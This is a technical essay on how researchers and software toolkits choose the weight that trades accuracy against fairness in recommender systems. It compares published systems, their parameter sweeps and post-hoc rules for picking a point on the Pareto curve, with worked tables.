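Other researchers have arrived at very different values. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (Zhu, Zhang and Yang, 2024) describes AFRL, which lets each user name the attributes, such as gender or age, that recommendations should ignore. *FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) adds a fairness check to a large language model that recommends films. *Fairness-aware Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Tang, Chen and Feng, 2023) introduces FairCDR, which uses people's video-watching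 history to recommend articles when they first join an article service. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* describes FairDDA, which removes links between users and items that seem to carry information about gender.

| System | Chosen value | Where the weight acts | Stated reason | Data behind the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFair | β = 0.4, then 0.5 | labels that the network learns to predict | best balance on rescaled curves | MovieLens-1M |
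| AFRL | λ = 1 and λ = 10 | training loss of one component | accuracy drops sharply at higher values | MovieLens-1M and Taobao |
| FACTER | λ = 0.7 | score that flags unfair recommendations | violations level off and accuracy is still decent | MovieLens-1M and Amazon |
| FairCDR | λ = 0.3 to 0.7 | training loss of the recommender | good fairness before accuracy decays | one Tencent platform |
| FairDDA | λ = 30 on one of three terms | training loss of the recommender | best balance among the values tried | MovieLens-1M |

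Converted to β, these values range from 0.03 to 0.77, but they are not directly comparable because the errors have different units. The stated reasons for choosing them are more alike. In each case, the researchers tried some values, looked at both errors, and picked a value that seemed a good compromise. None of them asked users or an operator how much accuracy a gain in fairness was worth.

Only FairCDR and FairDDA use the weight in the standard way, as a multiplier on a fairness penalty in the loss that trains the recommender. In AFRL, λ belongs to the loss of a single component, an encoder that rewrites each user's vector to hide the user's attributes:

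encoder loss = ‖new vector − original vector‖² − λ × (sum of the adversaries' guessing errors)

The first term measures how much of the original vector is preserved, so it relates to accuracy only indirectly. A separate network then learns to rank items by minimizing the pairwise loss, which has no fairness term.

### AFRL needs different values for different recommenders

Zhu and colleagues tried six values of λ, in powers of ten from 0.001 to 100. They chose 1 for MovieLens and 10 for Taobao because, they say, larger values drastically reduce accuracy without much gain in fairness. By that account, a developer who used Taobao's 10 on MovieLens would lose a lot of accuracy for little gain in fairness.

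Giving one value per dataset is a simplification, because AFRL is an add-on to an existing recommender and Zhu and colleagues combined it with four of them. The settings they list match the values in their explanation in only five of the eight cases.

| Base recommender | λ on MovieLens-1M | λ on Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| PMF, a matrix factorisation | 0.1 | 10 |
| DeepModel, a deep neural network | 0.1 | 1 |
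| SASRec, which models the order of a user's choices | 1 | 10 |
| BERT4Rec, which also models order | 1 | 10 |

The chosen λ for matrix factorisation is a hundred times larger on Taobao than on MovieLens. On MovieLens, switching from matrix factorisation to SASRec changes λ by a factor of ten.

The widely spaced candidates could exaggerate some of these differences. If the best values for two recommenders were really 0.3 and 0.35, the nearest candidates would be 0.1 and 1, and a trivial difference would look tenfold. Rounding alone can't explain the hundredfold difference, because true best values whose nearest candidates are 0.1 and 10 must differ by at least a factor of ten.

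A larger λ didn't produce a fairer result either. Zhu and colleagues measure fairness by training a classifier to guess an attribute from the user vectors. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing at random and 1 for perfect guessing. For SASRec with gender as the sensitive attribute, the results were:

| | MovieLens-1M, λ = 1 | Taobao, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender AUC without AFRL | 0.755 | 0.708 |
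| Gender AUC with AFRL | 0.554 | 0.594 |
| Loss of NDCG@10 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Recommendation accuracy fell by almost the same amount on the two datasets. AFRL removed 79% of the classifier's advantage over random guessing on MovieLens but only 55% on Taobao, even though the multiplier was larger on Taobao.

The results are more encouraging when only the attribute changes. On MovieLens with SASRec and λ = 1, AFRL removed 79% of the classifier's advantage for gender, 85% for age and 82% for occupation, so a single value worked about equally well for all three. But the encoder trained against adversaries for all three attributes at once, so this doesn't show how well the same value would work for an attribute left out of training.

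AFRL's second weight, β, is harder to copy because the paper defines it in two ways. It belongs to the encoders that each extract a single attribute from the user's vector. In the first formula, β multiplies the term that discards everything else, but in the formula used for training, it multiplies the term that keeps the attribute. The two formulas agree at β = 1, the value for most of the combinations. At β = 0.1, the value for two recommenders on MovieLens, the relative importance of the terms differs by a factor of 100 between the formulas.

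### FACTER's choice of 0.7

FACTER leaves the language model's parameters alone. It calculates a score for each recommendation,

score = prediction error + λ × difference from comparable users

The prediction error measures the distance in meaning between the recommended item and a known good answer for that user. The second term is the largest distance between this recommendation and those for users with similar histories but a different gender, age or other protected attribute. If the score exceeds a threshold, FACTER records a violation, adds the case to the model's instructions as an example to avoid, and lowers the threshold. A λ of 0.7 therefore affects which recommendations trigger a correction.

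Fayyazi and colleagues tested five values. The MovieLens test had 750 cases and the Amazon test had 1,125.

| λ | MovieLens violations | MovieLens NDCG@10 | Amazon violations | Amazon NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.446 | 41 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.445 | 25 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.431 | 21 | 0.341 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.419 | 17 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.395 | 12 | 0.312 |

The reason given for the default of 0.7 is that the number of violations stops falling there. This holds on MovieLens, where the number stays at 2, but on Amazon it falls by another 29% between 0.7 and 0.9. Even on MovieLens, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 prevents only 3 more violations in 750 cases, which could easily be chance, and reduces NDCG by 6%.

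What counts as a violation also changes with λ, because λ is part of the score that defines one. Suppose one recommendation has a prediction error of 0.5 and differs by 0.2 from those given to comparable users, while another has an error of 0.2 and a difference of 0.6. At λ = 0.1 their scores are 0.52 and 0.26, so the less accurate one is more likely to count as a violation. At λ = 0.9 the scores are 0.68 and 0.74, so the more unequal one is more likely to count. A measure of unfairness that didn't depend on λ would make the comparison between values of λ much clearer.

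The headline result also conflicts with the sweep. The paper gives λ = 0.7 as the setting for its main experiments, which produced 5 violations on MovieLens and an NDCG of 0.445, but the sweep has those figures at λ = 0.3. A third test, of how similar two users must be to be compared, also used λ = 0.7 and included the standard similarity setting, but produced 8 violations and an NDCG of 0.440. The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy, because the three models in the paper all had an NDCG between 0.440 and 0.451, well above the 0.419 in the sweep.

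FACTER is fairer than UP5, an earlier fair recommender that had 28 violations and an NDCG of 0.427, on both the headline figures and the sweep's figures for 0.7. It is more accurate than UP5 on the headline figures but less accurate on the sweep's. A reader who adopts 0.7 because of the headline result may not get that result.

### What a copied number leaves out

Tang and colleagues suggest values of λ between 0.3 and 0.7, after trying five values from 0.1 to 0.9 on one Tencent platform. Their fairness penalty is the gap between two groups' average squared errors, but their accuracy loss, as printed, is a sum over all the ratings. The accuracy loss therefore grows relative to the penalty as the amount of data increases.

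Training used batches of 128. If each batch contains 128 ratings and the code follows the printed formula, the accuracy loss is 128 times the average squared error. A λ of 0.5 then has the same effect as a λ of 0.004 in a loss that uses averages, and doubling the batch size would halve the influence of the fairness penalty. Removing the penalty made fairness much worse in Tang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the code may use averages. Anyone who reuses the 0.5 needs to know whether the code sums or averages the errors.

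FairDDA's weight of 30 multiplies a measure of statistical dependence between the system's user vectors and a second set of vectors trained to reveal gender. The measure is zero when the two sets are independent. The researchers tried weights of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. FairCDR's highest candidate is 0.9, so even a range of values to search may not carry over to another penalty.

### Starting values in software

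Developers often first see a fairness weight in sample code. An add-on to TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes MinDiff, a method that penalises a model when its scores have different distributions for two groups. The example in the add-on's description sets the penalty's weight to 1.0, with a comment beside it that developers should tune this value.

If the model's own loss has a multiplier of 1, a weight of 1.0 corresponds to β = 0.5, the same formal balance as DeepFair's default. Bobadilla and colleagues present DeepFair's default as a finding, whereas the comment in the MinDiff example marks its weight as a placeholder. TensorFlow's *Overview* of MinDiff, last updated in 2022, recommends no value. It advises the product owner to decide deliberately how to balance MinDiff's effect against performance on the original task.

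That advice leaves the decision to the product owner, who knows what the product is for, but it doesn't help them choose a number. It also depends on the product owner knowing there is a decision to make, and they may never find out if an engineer leaves the example's 1.0 in place and the model works.

FairDiverse, the toolkit by Xu and colleagues, stores its defaults in separate files for data processing, for each model and for evaluation. A developer's own configuration file overrides them. The instructions include reviewing all the default parameters before running anything. Each fairness method has its own settings, so the toolkit has no single default weight.

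Some other defaults may also affect fairness. For example, the data-processing settings include a threshold that filters out users with few interactions. If members of a minority use a service less because its recommendations suit them poorly, this filter could remove many of them before training begins, and changing β would not restore their ratings to the training data.

Xu and colleagues also compare their toolkit with Fairlearn and AIF360, two general fairness libraries designed mainly for classification, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan. They say the libraries' methods can't be applied directly to ranking. A starting value from either library would therefore be weak evidence for the right weight in a recommender.

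### Comparisons at default settings

Researchers also use defaults to compare methods. Xu and colleagues ran their toolkit's methods at default settings on data from Steam, a computer games shop. The Gini index measures how unequally the recommendations are spread over categories of games, so lower is more even. The table shows four of the eleven methods that act during training or through a language model's instructions.

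| Method | NDCG, top 10 | Gini, top 10 | NDCG, top 20 | Gini, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reg (penalty on the gap between two groups' scores) | 0.298 | 0.727 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| FairDual (adjusts the weight of each training example) | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.348 | 0.658 |
| FairNeg (changes which unchosen items training uses) | 0.296 | 0.667 | 0.321 | 0.616 |
| Llama3 with fairness instructions | 0.030 | 0.733 | 0.044 | 0.620 |

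In the top ten places, FairDual is better than Reg on both measures. But each row is a single point on a trade-off curve, so this doesn't show that FairDual is the better method. A stronger penalty might give Reg a lower Gini index than FairDual, with some loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their goal is to show how to analyse such results, not to compare the models.

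List length is another default that changes the outcome. In the top 20, Reg has a lower Gini index than FairDual, so FairDual no longer does better than Reg on both measures. The change is larger for Llama3. In the top ten, its recommendations are less evenly spread than those of seven of the eight methods that don't use a language model, but in the top 20 they are more evenly spread than those of seven of the eight. Xu and colleagues' observation that methods based on language models are generally fairer fits the top-20 results much better than the top-ten results.

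Experiments at the default setting are still useful for checking that the code works and letting another team reproduce the results. They also show what a developer will get without tuning, which matters if many developers never tune. To find out which method offers the better compromise between accuracy and fairness, researchers need to run each one at several weights and compare the curves, as Zhu and colleagues did for AFRL and its competitors.

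### Does any value carry over?

A direct test would involve choosing a weight on one dataset, using it unchanged on another, and comparing the result with that of the best weight for the second dataset. None of these papers reports such a test, but FACTER's sweep contains enough data for a rough version, assuming its reported violation counts are accurate.

Suppose a developer wants the fewest violations with NDCG no more than 3% below the best in the sweep. This gives λ = 0.3 on MovieLens and λ = 0.7 on Amazon. Using 0.3 on Amazon results in 25 violations instead of 17. Using 0.7 on MovieLens puts NDCG 6% below the best, which is twice the developer's limit. A limit of 4% would change the MovieLens choice to 0.5, but the two datasets would still need different values.

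FairDDA's results show that the accuracy lost to fairness can also change with the data. The experiments compared the system with and without its dependence penalty on MovieLens-1M and Last.fm. They measured the gap between the items men and women were recommended, and the same gap counting only recommendations that matched users' actual choices.

| Effect of adding the penalty | MovieLens-1M | Last.fm |
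|---|---|---|
| Loss of NDCG@10 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Reduction in the gap for all recommendations | 52% | 54% |
| Reduction in the gap for successful recommendations | 39% | 28% |

The penalty roughly halved the first gap on both datasets, but it reduced accuracy about four times as much on Last.fm. Someone who accepted the trade-off on MovieLens might reasonably choose a lower weight for Last.fm. The second gap also shrank less on Last.fm, so a developer who cares mainly about successful recommendations would get a smaller benefit there and lose more accuracy. The paper plots its sweep of weights only for MovieLens, so we can't tell how much a different weight would have helped on Last.fm.

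An appendix repeats the MovieLens experiment with 21 occupations in place of two genders. The gap falls from 0.292 to 0.213 for occupation and from 0.292 to 0.118 for gender. The two starting values are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely with such different groupings. The size of the improvement for occupation is therefore doubtful, so the comparison is weak evidence that the method is less effective with many groups.

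Results for FairCDR vary even when λ is tuned within the same five values. Tang and colleagues tested two pairs of services and three amounts of training data, and the final gap in squared error between the groups ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0240, a thirtyfold difference. When they replaced the underlying matrix factorisation with two neural recommenders, the gap stayed between 0.006 and 0.008. That suggests the method works with different recommenders, but since they tuned the settings on validation data, it doesn't show that one value of λ would work for all of them.

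There is little good evidence that a default value chosen on one dataset carries over to others. The best evidence is AFRL's results across gender, age and occupation, but it comes from one recommender on one dataset. Zhu and colleagues successfully reused a procedure for choosing the value. On both MovieLens and Taobao, they stopped adjusting the weight before accuracy fell sharply, which led them to different values.

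### When a default is useful

A default makes experiments easier to repeat. If a paper or toolkit records every setting, another team can run the same experiment and notice if the results differ. Readers can see the conflicting figures for FACTER at λ = 0.7 only because Fayyazi and colleagues published their settings and sweep. A default also gives developers a common starting point, so they can get a system running and then test the effect of raising or lowering the weight.

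For these purposes, the default value only has to be documented, even if it isn't a good compromise, along with the details that give it meaning: the base recommender, the fairness measure, and whether the losses are sums or averages. But a default can look like a recommendation. A value such as 0.5 seems especially neutral, and a developer may keep it without checking how it affects the service's users.

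The harm from reusing a default on other data depends on how sensitive the results are to the setting. FACTER has another parameter, γ, which controls how slowly the threshold falls after a violation, and Fayyazi and colleagues call 0.95 a good default for it. On Amazon, every value they tried from 0.85 to 0.99 led to about four violations by the fifth round, so a developer who keeps 0.95 risks little. The results are more sensitive to the fairness weight, λ. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces NDCG by 11% on MovieLens and halves the number of violations on Amazon.

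## Can a rule pick the best point on the curve?

A developer who can't safely copy a weight from another system can still copy a procedure for choosing one. Usually, after a sweep, the developer rescales both errors so that each runs from 0 to 1 along the trade-off curve, uses a fixed rule to select a model, and keeps that model's weight. This choice is less objective than it looks. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same curve gets the same answer, but several rules are in use, and they often lead to different weights.

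### The common rules

The utopia point is a = 0, u = 0, where a is the rescaled accuracy error and u is the rescaled unfairness. It combines the best value of each, and no model reaches it if there is a trade-off between them.

| Rule | Model it selects | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | a = u | both ends of each range |
| Distance to utopia | smallest √(a² + u²) | both ends of each range |
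| Bend, or knee | sharpest turn in the curve | the scale of each axis |
| Area (hypervolume of one model) | largest (1 − a)(1 − u) | the worst value of each error |
| Cap | lowest u with a under a limit, or the reverse | the limit |

Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, compare several such rules and note that their field has no agreed way to choose one model from the curve. The bend in the curve is intuitively appealing because moving away from it in either direction improves one objective a little and worsens the other a lot.

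On a continuous curve, the equal-error rule also minimises the larger of the two errors. The curve runs from a = 0, u = 1 to a = 1, u = 0, so a − u goes from −1 to 1 and must pass through zero. Suppose both errors equal t there. No point on the curve dominates another, so every other point is worse on one of the errors, and its larger error is above t. If a list of separate models contains none with equal errors, the developer minimises the larger error instead. This is equivalent to applying the Chebyshev loss, with equal weights, to finished models. If Bobadilla and colleagues took DeepFair's 0.4 from the point where their stretched curves cross, they used the equal-error rule too.

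Economists call this point the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for two people bargaining over an agreement. Each person has a worst case, what they get if the talks fail, and a best case, the most they could hope for. The solution moves both people the same fraction of the way from worst to best, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If accuracy and fairness were the bargainers, with 1 as the worst case and 0 as the best, their gains would be 1 − a and 1 − u, which are equal when a = u. The area rule corresponds to John Nash's older solution, which maximises the product of the two gains.

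The analogy to negotiation is limited because negotiators who fail to agree actually end up with the worst case, while nobody plans to fall back on the worst accuracy on a trade-off curve, which is just that of the fairest model in the sweep. Accuracy and fairness also aren't people with a claim to equal treatment. The analogy works better when the two errors affect different people, such as buyers who want relevant suggestions and sellers who want exposure.

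### One curve, three answers

Here are six invented models from one sweep. The bend is the change in the curve's direction at each model, in degrees.

| Normalised weight | Accuracy error | Unfairness | Larger error | Distance to utopia | Bend | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 | **0.35** | 0.47 | 1 | 0.45 |
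| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.45** | **34** | **0.48** |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 15 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Minimising the larger error gives a weight of 0.37. The distance, bend and area rules all give 0.5. Capping the accuracy error at 0.1 leaves only the models at 0.7 and 1, and gives 0.7 because that model is fairer. These three weights would produce quite different services, since unfairness is more than twice as high at 0.7 as at 0.37.

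Raising the weight from 0.37 to 0.5 reduces the accuracy error by 0.15 and raises unfairness by 0.09. This is an improvement under the distance rule but not under the larger-error rule, because the larger error rises from 0.35 to 0.40. Both rules belong to a family formed by replacing the squares in the distance formula with a power p. At p = 1 the rule is a plain sum of the errors, and as p grows it approaches the larger-error rule. In this example, p = 3 still gives a weight of 0.5, but p = 4 gives 0.37. Nothing about the recommender or its users indicates which power is right.

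The bend rule depends on the units. Paparella and colleagues list its angle-based version as needing no rescaling, but changing the scale of one axis changes the angles. If we divide every unfairness value in the table by five, the sharpest turn moves to the model at weight 1, the least fair of the six. (At the two ends of the curve, the method measures the turn from a vertical or horizontal line.)

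Another version of the bend rule draws many random weights and selects the model that most often has the lowest weighted sum. The model at 0.5 has the lowest sum for 31% of all possible weights, and the model at 0 for 29%. With 100 random weights, the model at 0 would come out ahead more than a third of the time, so two developers with the same curve could get very different recommenders.

The result also depends on which weights the developer tried. The model at 0.37 has the lowest weighted sum only for weights between about 0.362 and 0.375. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss it, and the larger-error rule would then select the model at 0.5.

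A cap makes the preference explicit. A company can state the cap in the original units, for example that NDCG may fall by at most 3%, and its meaning doesn't change when someone adds an extreme run that would stretch a min–max range. However, a cap doesn't account for how much a small relaxation would gain. If the developer caps unfairness at 0.39, the most accurate model allowed has an error of 0.35. Raising the cap to 0.40 lowers that error to 0.20.

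### Measuring each user's distance

The rules above use errors averaged over all users. Paparella and colleagues' own rule, Population Distance from Utopia (PDU), measures a distance dⱼ for each user j, and selects the model with the lowest

PDU = log(d₁² + d₂² + … )

The derivation assumes that the distances are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. That can't be exactly true, because a distance is never negative, but the sum of squares makes sense without that assumption. The logarithm doesn't affect which model ranks first.

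If all users share the same utopia point, the average squared distance from it equals the squared distance of the average score plus the variance of the users' scores. PDU therefore penalises uneven results. Recall is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the recommendations. Suppose one model gives every user a recall of 0.5, and another gives half the users 1 and the other half 0. Both average 0.5, but the average squared distance from perfect recall is 0.25 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so the first has the better PDU.

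Paparella and colleagues tested the rules on 48 versions of EASEᴿ, a simple recommender with one setting that limits overfitting. Their curve comes from varying that setting, not a fairness weight. They measured accuracy by recall, and fairness to providers by the share of each recommendation list made up of less popular, or "long-tail", items. The table shows the setting each rule selected on ratings of books (Goodreads) and music (Amazon), with the resulting recall and long-tail share.

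| Rule | Goodreads | Amazon Music |
|---|---|---|
| PDU | 0.5 (0.043, 4.4%) | 0.3 (0.063, 19.8%) |
| Area | 0.5 (0.043, 4.4%) | 1 (0.068, 19.0%) |
| Distance to utopia | 1 (0.050, 3.6%) | 10 (0.085, 13.1%) |
| Equal-weight average | 0.3 (0.038, 4.9%) | 10 (0.085, 13.1%) |
| Bend, with random weights | 90 (0.083, 1.0%) | 80 (0.096, 7.7%) |
| PDU with personal targets | 60 (0.082, 1.1%) | 0.3 (0.063, 19.8%) |

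The six rules selected five different settings on Goodreads and four on Amazon Music. On Goodreads, the highest recall among these settings is more than twice the lowest.

Paparella and colleagues attribute the difference between PDU and the ordinary distance rule to the spread of individual users' scores, but scale seems to matter too. On Goodreads, the average user distances they report for PDU, about 1.35, fit raw scores, while their ordinary distances of 0.72 to 0.99 fit rescaled ones. On Amazon Music, the ordinary rule applied to raw averages would select 0.3 from the versions in the table, as PDU does, so rescaling alone could explain the disagreement there. On Goodreads it would select 60 and still differ from PDU, so the spread of users' scores does seem to matter, though the average user distance is only slightly lower for PDU's choice (1.350) than for the ordinary rule's (1.352).

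Choosing a utopia point means deciding what would be ideal. In this experiment, the point represents perfect recall and lists made up entirely of unpopular items, which would be unfair to the providers of popular ones. The version with personal targets replaces the goal of entirely unpopular lists with a target share of long-tail items for each user, calculated from the popularity of the items in that user's history.

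The personal targets average 65% on Goodreads. Paparella and colleagues say the version selected with these targets follows users' tastes better because its errors vary less from user to user. But its lists contain only 1.1% long-tail items, further from the target than the 4.4% in PDU's original choice. PDU's choice more likely changed because lowering the target from 100% to 65% reduces the penalty for missing it, so the new version's higher recall counts for more.

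Paparella and colleagues also applied the rules to web search, where ranking quality trades off against speed, using 6,306 test queries. Among rankers built from decision trees, PDU and ordinary distance both selected the most accurate one. Its NDCG was 0.523, compared with 0.518 for the area rule's choice, but it took about eight times as long per document. They consider it the better selection, but a company that pays for the computing time might prefer the faster ranker.

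### Measuring from a point on the curve

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, object that a utopia point may be impossible to reach. Their alternative, Distance to Pareto Frontier (DPFR), uses the test data to compute the curve of best achievable pairs of relevance and fairness scores, then measures how far each finished recommender is from one chosen point on that curve. Fairness here means that items get equal exposure.

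The algorithm from the first section builds the curve. It starts with the most relevant lists and swaps in under-exposed items. Each swap removes the item that appears in the most lists, generally starting with users who have it near the bottom of their list, where removing it does the least harm. The process stops when no item appears more often than it would if appearances were divided equally. With 1,000 users, 500 items and lists of ten, that limit is 20 appearances.

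In the 2026 extension of this work, Rampisela and colleagues compared the algorithm's curves with exact ones. They had to use samples of two to five users and at most five items, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 for a single user. Depending on the dataset, 93% to 100% of the curves matched exactly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close the match is for thousands of users.

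Lists that achieve the points on the curve exist, but a real recommender can't count on finding them because it doesn't know what people will choose next. On listening data from Last.fm, the best of the 16 systems tested had an NDCG of 0.261, while the curve starts at 1. For a developer choosing among real models, the reference point may be almost as hard to reach as a utopia point.

### Does averaging mislead?

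Rampisela and colleagues developed DPFR partly because averaging a relevance score and a fairness score can be misleading about which model is best. In their main illustration, model A is the fairest, model B is the most relevant, and model C is a compromise.

| Model | Average score (higher is better) | Distance to the curve's midpoint (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.425 | 0.578 |
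| C | 0.50 | 0.376 |

Averaging ranks A first, while distance favors C. In the 2025 experiments, which covered six datasets and 12 pairs of measures, the two methods gave different winners 29% of the time, ranging from 0% on a set of Amazon beauty products to 58% on Last.fm. The 2026 extension added artificial recommenders whose relevance fell in steps from the maximum to zero, and for these the winners differed 74% of the time.

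These figures show that the methods differ, but not which one is right, because the comparison uses DPFR as the standard. Rampisela and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness scores usually varying more between systems than relevance scores do, so that they dominate the average. In their example, three models have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging ranks the third model first, as fairness alone would. But DPFR would also rank it first for any reference point at least as good as all three models on both measures, because the third model gives up 0.02 of relevance for 0.2 of fairness compared with the first.

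The extension also shows that averaging is itself a distance rule. Suppose the reference point has relevance R and fairness F, and a model has lower scores r and f. Adding the two shortfalls, instead of squaring them, gives

(R − r) + (F − f) = (R + F) − (r + f)

The first bracket on the right is the same for every model, so the model with the highest average has the smallest distance. Averaging and DPFR then disagree only because DPFR squares the shortfalls. Rampisela and colleagues reject a third option, using only the larger shortfall, because it reduces the evaluation to one aspect. That objection is reasonable when all the models fall much further short on relevance than on fairness. It is weaker along a trade-off curve, where minimising the larger shortfall leads to the point where the two are equal.

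Ranking models by their distance from a point on the curve can place a model above one that dominates it, a flaw that distance from utopia avoids. Suppose the reference point has a relevance of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.3. Two models both have a relevance of 0.25, but the first has a fairness of 0.3 and the second 0.6. The second dominates the first because it is equally relevant and fairer. But its distance from the reference point is 0.72 and the first model's is 0.65, so DPFR ranks the first model higher. This can happen whenever a model beats the reference point on one measure. A developer can avoid it by removing dominated models before applying the rule.

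### Choosing α

DPFR needs a number, α, that sets which point on the curve to measure from. At α = 0 the reference is the most relevant point, at α = 1 it is the fairest, and at α = 0.5 it is halfway along the curve's length. Among the six invented models, α = 0.5 selects the one at a normalised weight of 0.37, and α = 0.4 selects the one at 0.5. Rescaling one of the measures also moves the midpoint, because it changes the lengths of different parts of the curve by different amounts.

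Rampisela and colleagues varied α in steps of 0.01 and measured how closely DPFR's ranking of the 16 systems agreed with rankings by relevance alone and by fairness alone. On Last.fm, raising α generally moved DPFR's ranking closer to the fairness ranking and further from the relevance ranking, as expected. On three of the six datasets, α made almost no difference. Either the curve was so short that one set of recommendations could be nearly perfect on both measures, or the systems had such similar relevance scores that fairness determined the order.

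The evaluation still accounts for fairness when α is 0, because the distance includes both scores. A weighted average ignores fairness at that setting, and its ranking changed much more abruptly as the weight varied.

For a balanced evaluation, the DPFR paper suggests the α at which DPFR agrees equally well with the relevance and fairness rankings. On Last.fm and the MovieLens datasets, this α was most often between 0.3 and 0.4. The other three datasets had no such α, so the paper recommends the one that comes closest to equal agreement. The result depends on which systems are ranked, so adding another could change it. The method also assumes that relevance and fairness should have equal influence, which is the preference α is supposed to express. As an alternative, the paper suggests requiring a minimum relevance score, such as an NDCG of 0.8, and measuring from the fairest point on the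 curve that meets it. This limits how much relevance can be lost, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

### Asking people to compare models

If the weight expresses a preference, a developer can try to find out what people prefer. Few people can say whether they want a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, but they may be able to say which of two systems they would rather have. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, work backwards from such comparisons to the weight. Their method is for classifiers, and assumes that a person judges each one by

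cost = (1 − λ) × cost of mistakes + λ × cost of differences between groups

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 − β in the notation for recommenders. Each of the two costs has its own unknown weights, because some mistakes may matter more than others, and differences between some pairs of groups may matter more than differences between other pairs.

The method finds the unknowns in three stages. It starts with pairs of classifiers that each have the same error rates in every group. This makes the second term zero, so the answers depend only on how the person weighs different mistakes. The next stage finds the weights on group differences, and the last finds λ. Each stage uses a form of binary search, where every round of answers narrows the range of possible values. For a given precision, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights.

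Suppose someone prefers the invented model at 0.5 to the one at 0.37 on a single trade-off curve. They accept 0.09 more unfairness for 0.15 less accuracy error, which implies a normalised weight above 0.375. If they also prefer the model at 0.5 to the one at 0.7, their weight is below about 0.68. These two preferences are enough to select the model at 0.5 from all six.

This method works only if the person's preferences fit the formula. Someone who considers a small gap between groups harmless and a larger one unacceptable wants a cap, which no single λ can describe. Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that the groups are known in advance and don't overlap, and that the data allow better-than-random predictions for each group. They prove that the method tolerates some inconsistent answers. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to costs that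 include squared terms. It also gives a shorter procedure for finding only λ when the other costs are known, as they are for a developer who has already chosen an accuracy loss and a fairness penalty.

The answers can come from many people instead of one. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that an internet company could show two versions to different users and treat the version with more engagement as preferred. This seems a poor way to choose a fairness weight, because engagement measures what people click on, not what they consider fair, and the majority would contribute most of the clicks.

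Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built the first working version for real people. Their study covered cancer diagnosis and didn't involve fairness. Ten participants compared pairs of classifiers that differed in how many cancers they caught and how many healthy patients they cleared. A binary search turned each participant's answers into a weight. Each participant then judged another 15 pairs, chosen at random.

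The recovered weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each participant's later choices, and 91% on average. There was no simpler method to compare this with. All ten participants considered missed cancers worse than false alarms, so a rule such as "prefer the classifier that catches more cancers" might also have predicted many of the choices. The interviews are better evidence for the approach. No participant could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, and they agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier. They also asked for a description of how each kind of mistake affects a patient.

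The participants' weights differed widely. One set implied that a missed cancer is about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and two others implied that it is about 31 times as bad. If ten people in their twenties disagree this much about a diagnosis, the buyers and sellers on a shopping site may well disagree about exposure, and the company would still have to decide whose answers set the weight.

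## Can training set the weight itself?

The rules in the last section require a finished sweep or people's answers before anyone can set a weight. Other methods adjust the weight during training, so the developer never enters one. Multi-gradient descent recalculates it at every step from the gradients of the two losses. Constrained training raises or lowers a multiplier on the fairness penalty until the recommender meets a stated limit.

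### The shortest combination of two gradients

Let g be the gradient of the accuracy loss and h the gradient of the fairness penalty. Gradient descent on the weighted sum of the two losses moves the model in the direction opposite to the combined gradient, βg + (1 − β)h. For a small step, each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with the combined gradient. For example, suppose g = (3, 1) and h = (−1, 1).

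| β | Combined gradient | Rate at which accuracy loss falls | Rate at which fairness penalty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (2, 1) | 7 | −1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.75, accuracy improves quickly but the fairness penalty rises. Multi-gradient descent avoids this by using the β between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. The combined gradient equals h + β(g − h), and setting the derivative of its squared length to zero gives

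β* = (h − g) · h / ‖g − h‖²

The method uses 0 if the result is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. Here h − g is (−4, 0), so β* = 4/16 = 0.25, which is the last row of the table. The two rates are equal in that row because the shortest combination is perpendicular to g − h, as it is whenever β* lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The formula has a surprising consequence if the developer first scales both gradients to length 1, a common step. Then g · g and h · h are both 1. Writing c for g · h,

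β* = (1 − c) / (2 − 2c) = 0.5

With two losses and unit-length gradients, the angle between the gradients cancels out, so training always sets the weight to 0.5. If the gradients are identical (c = 1), every β gives the same step.

### Where it stops

Multi-gradient descent stops when no direction improves both losses. The gradients then point in opposite directions, or one is zero, so some β makes the combined gradient zero. Every point on a smooth trade-off curve has this property, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

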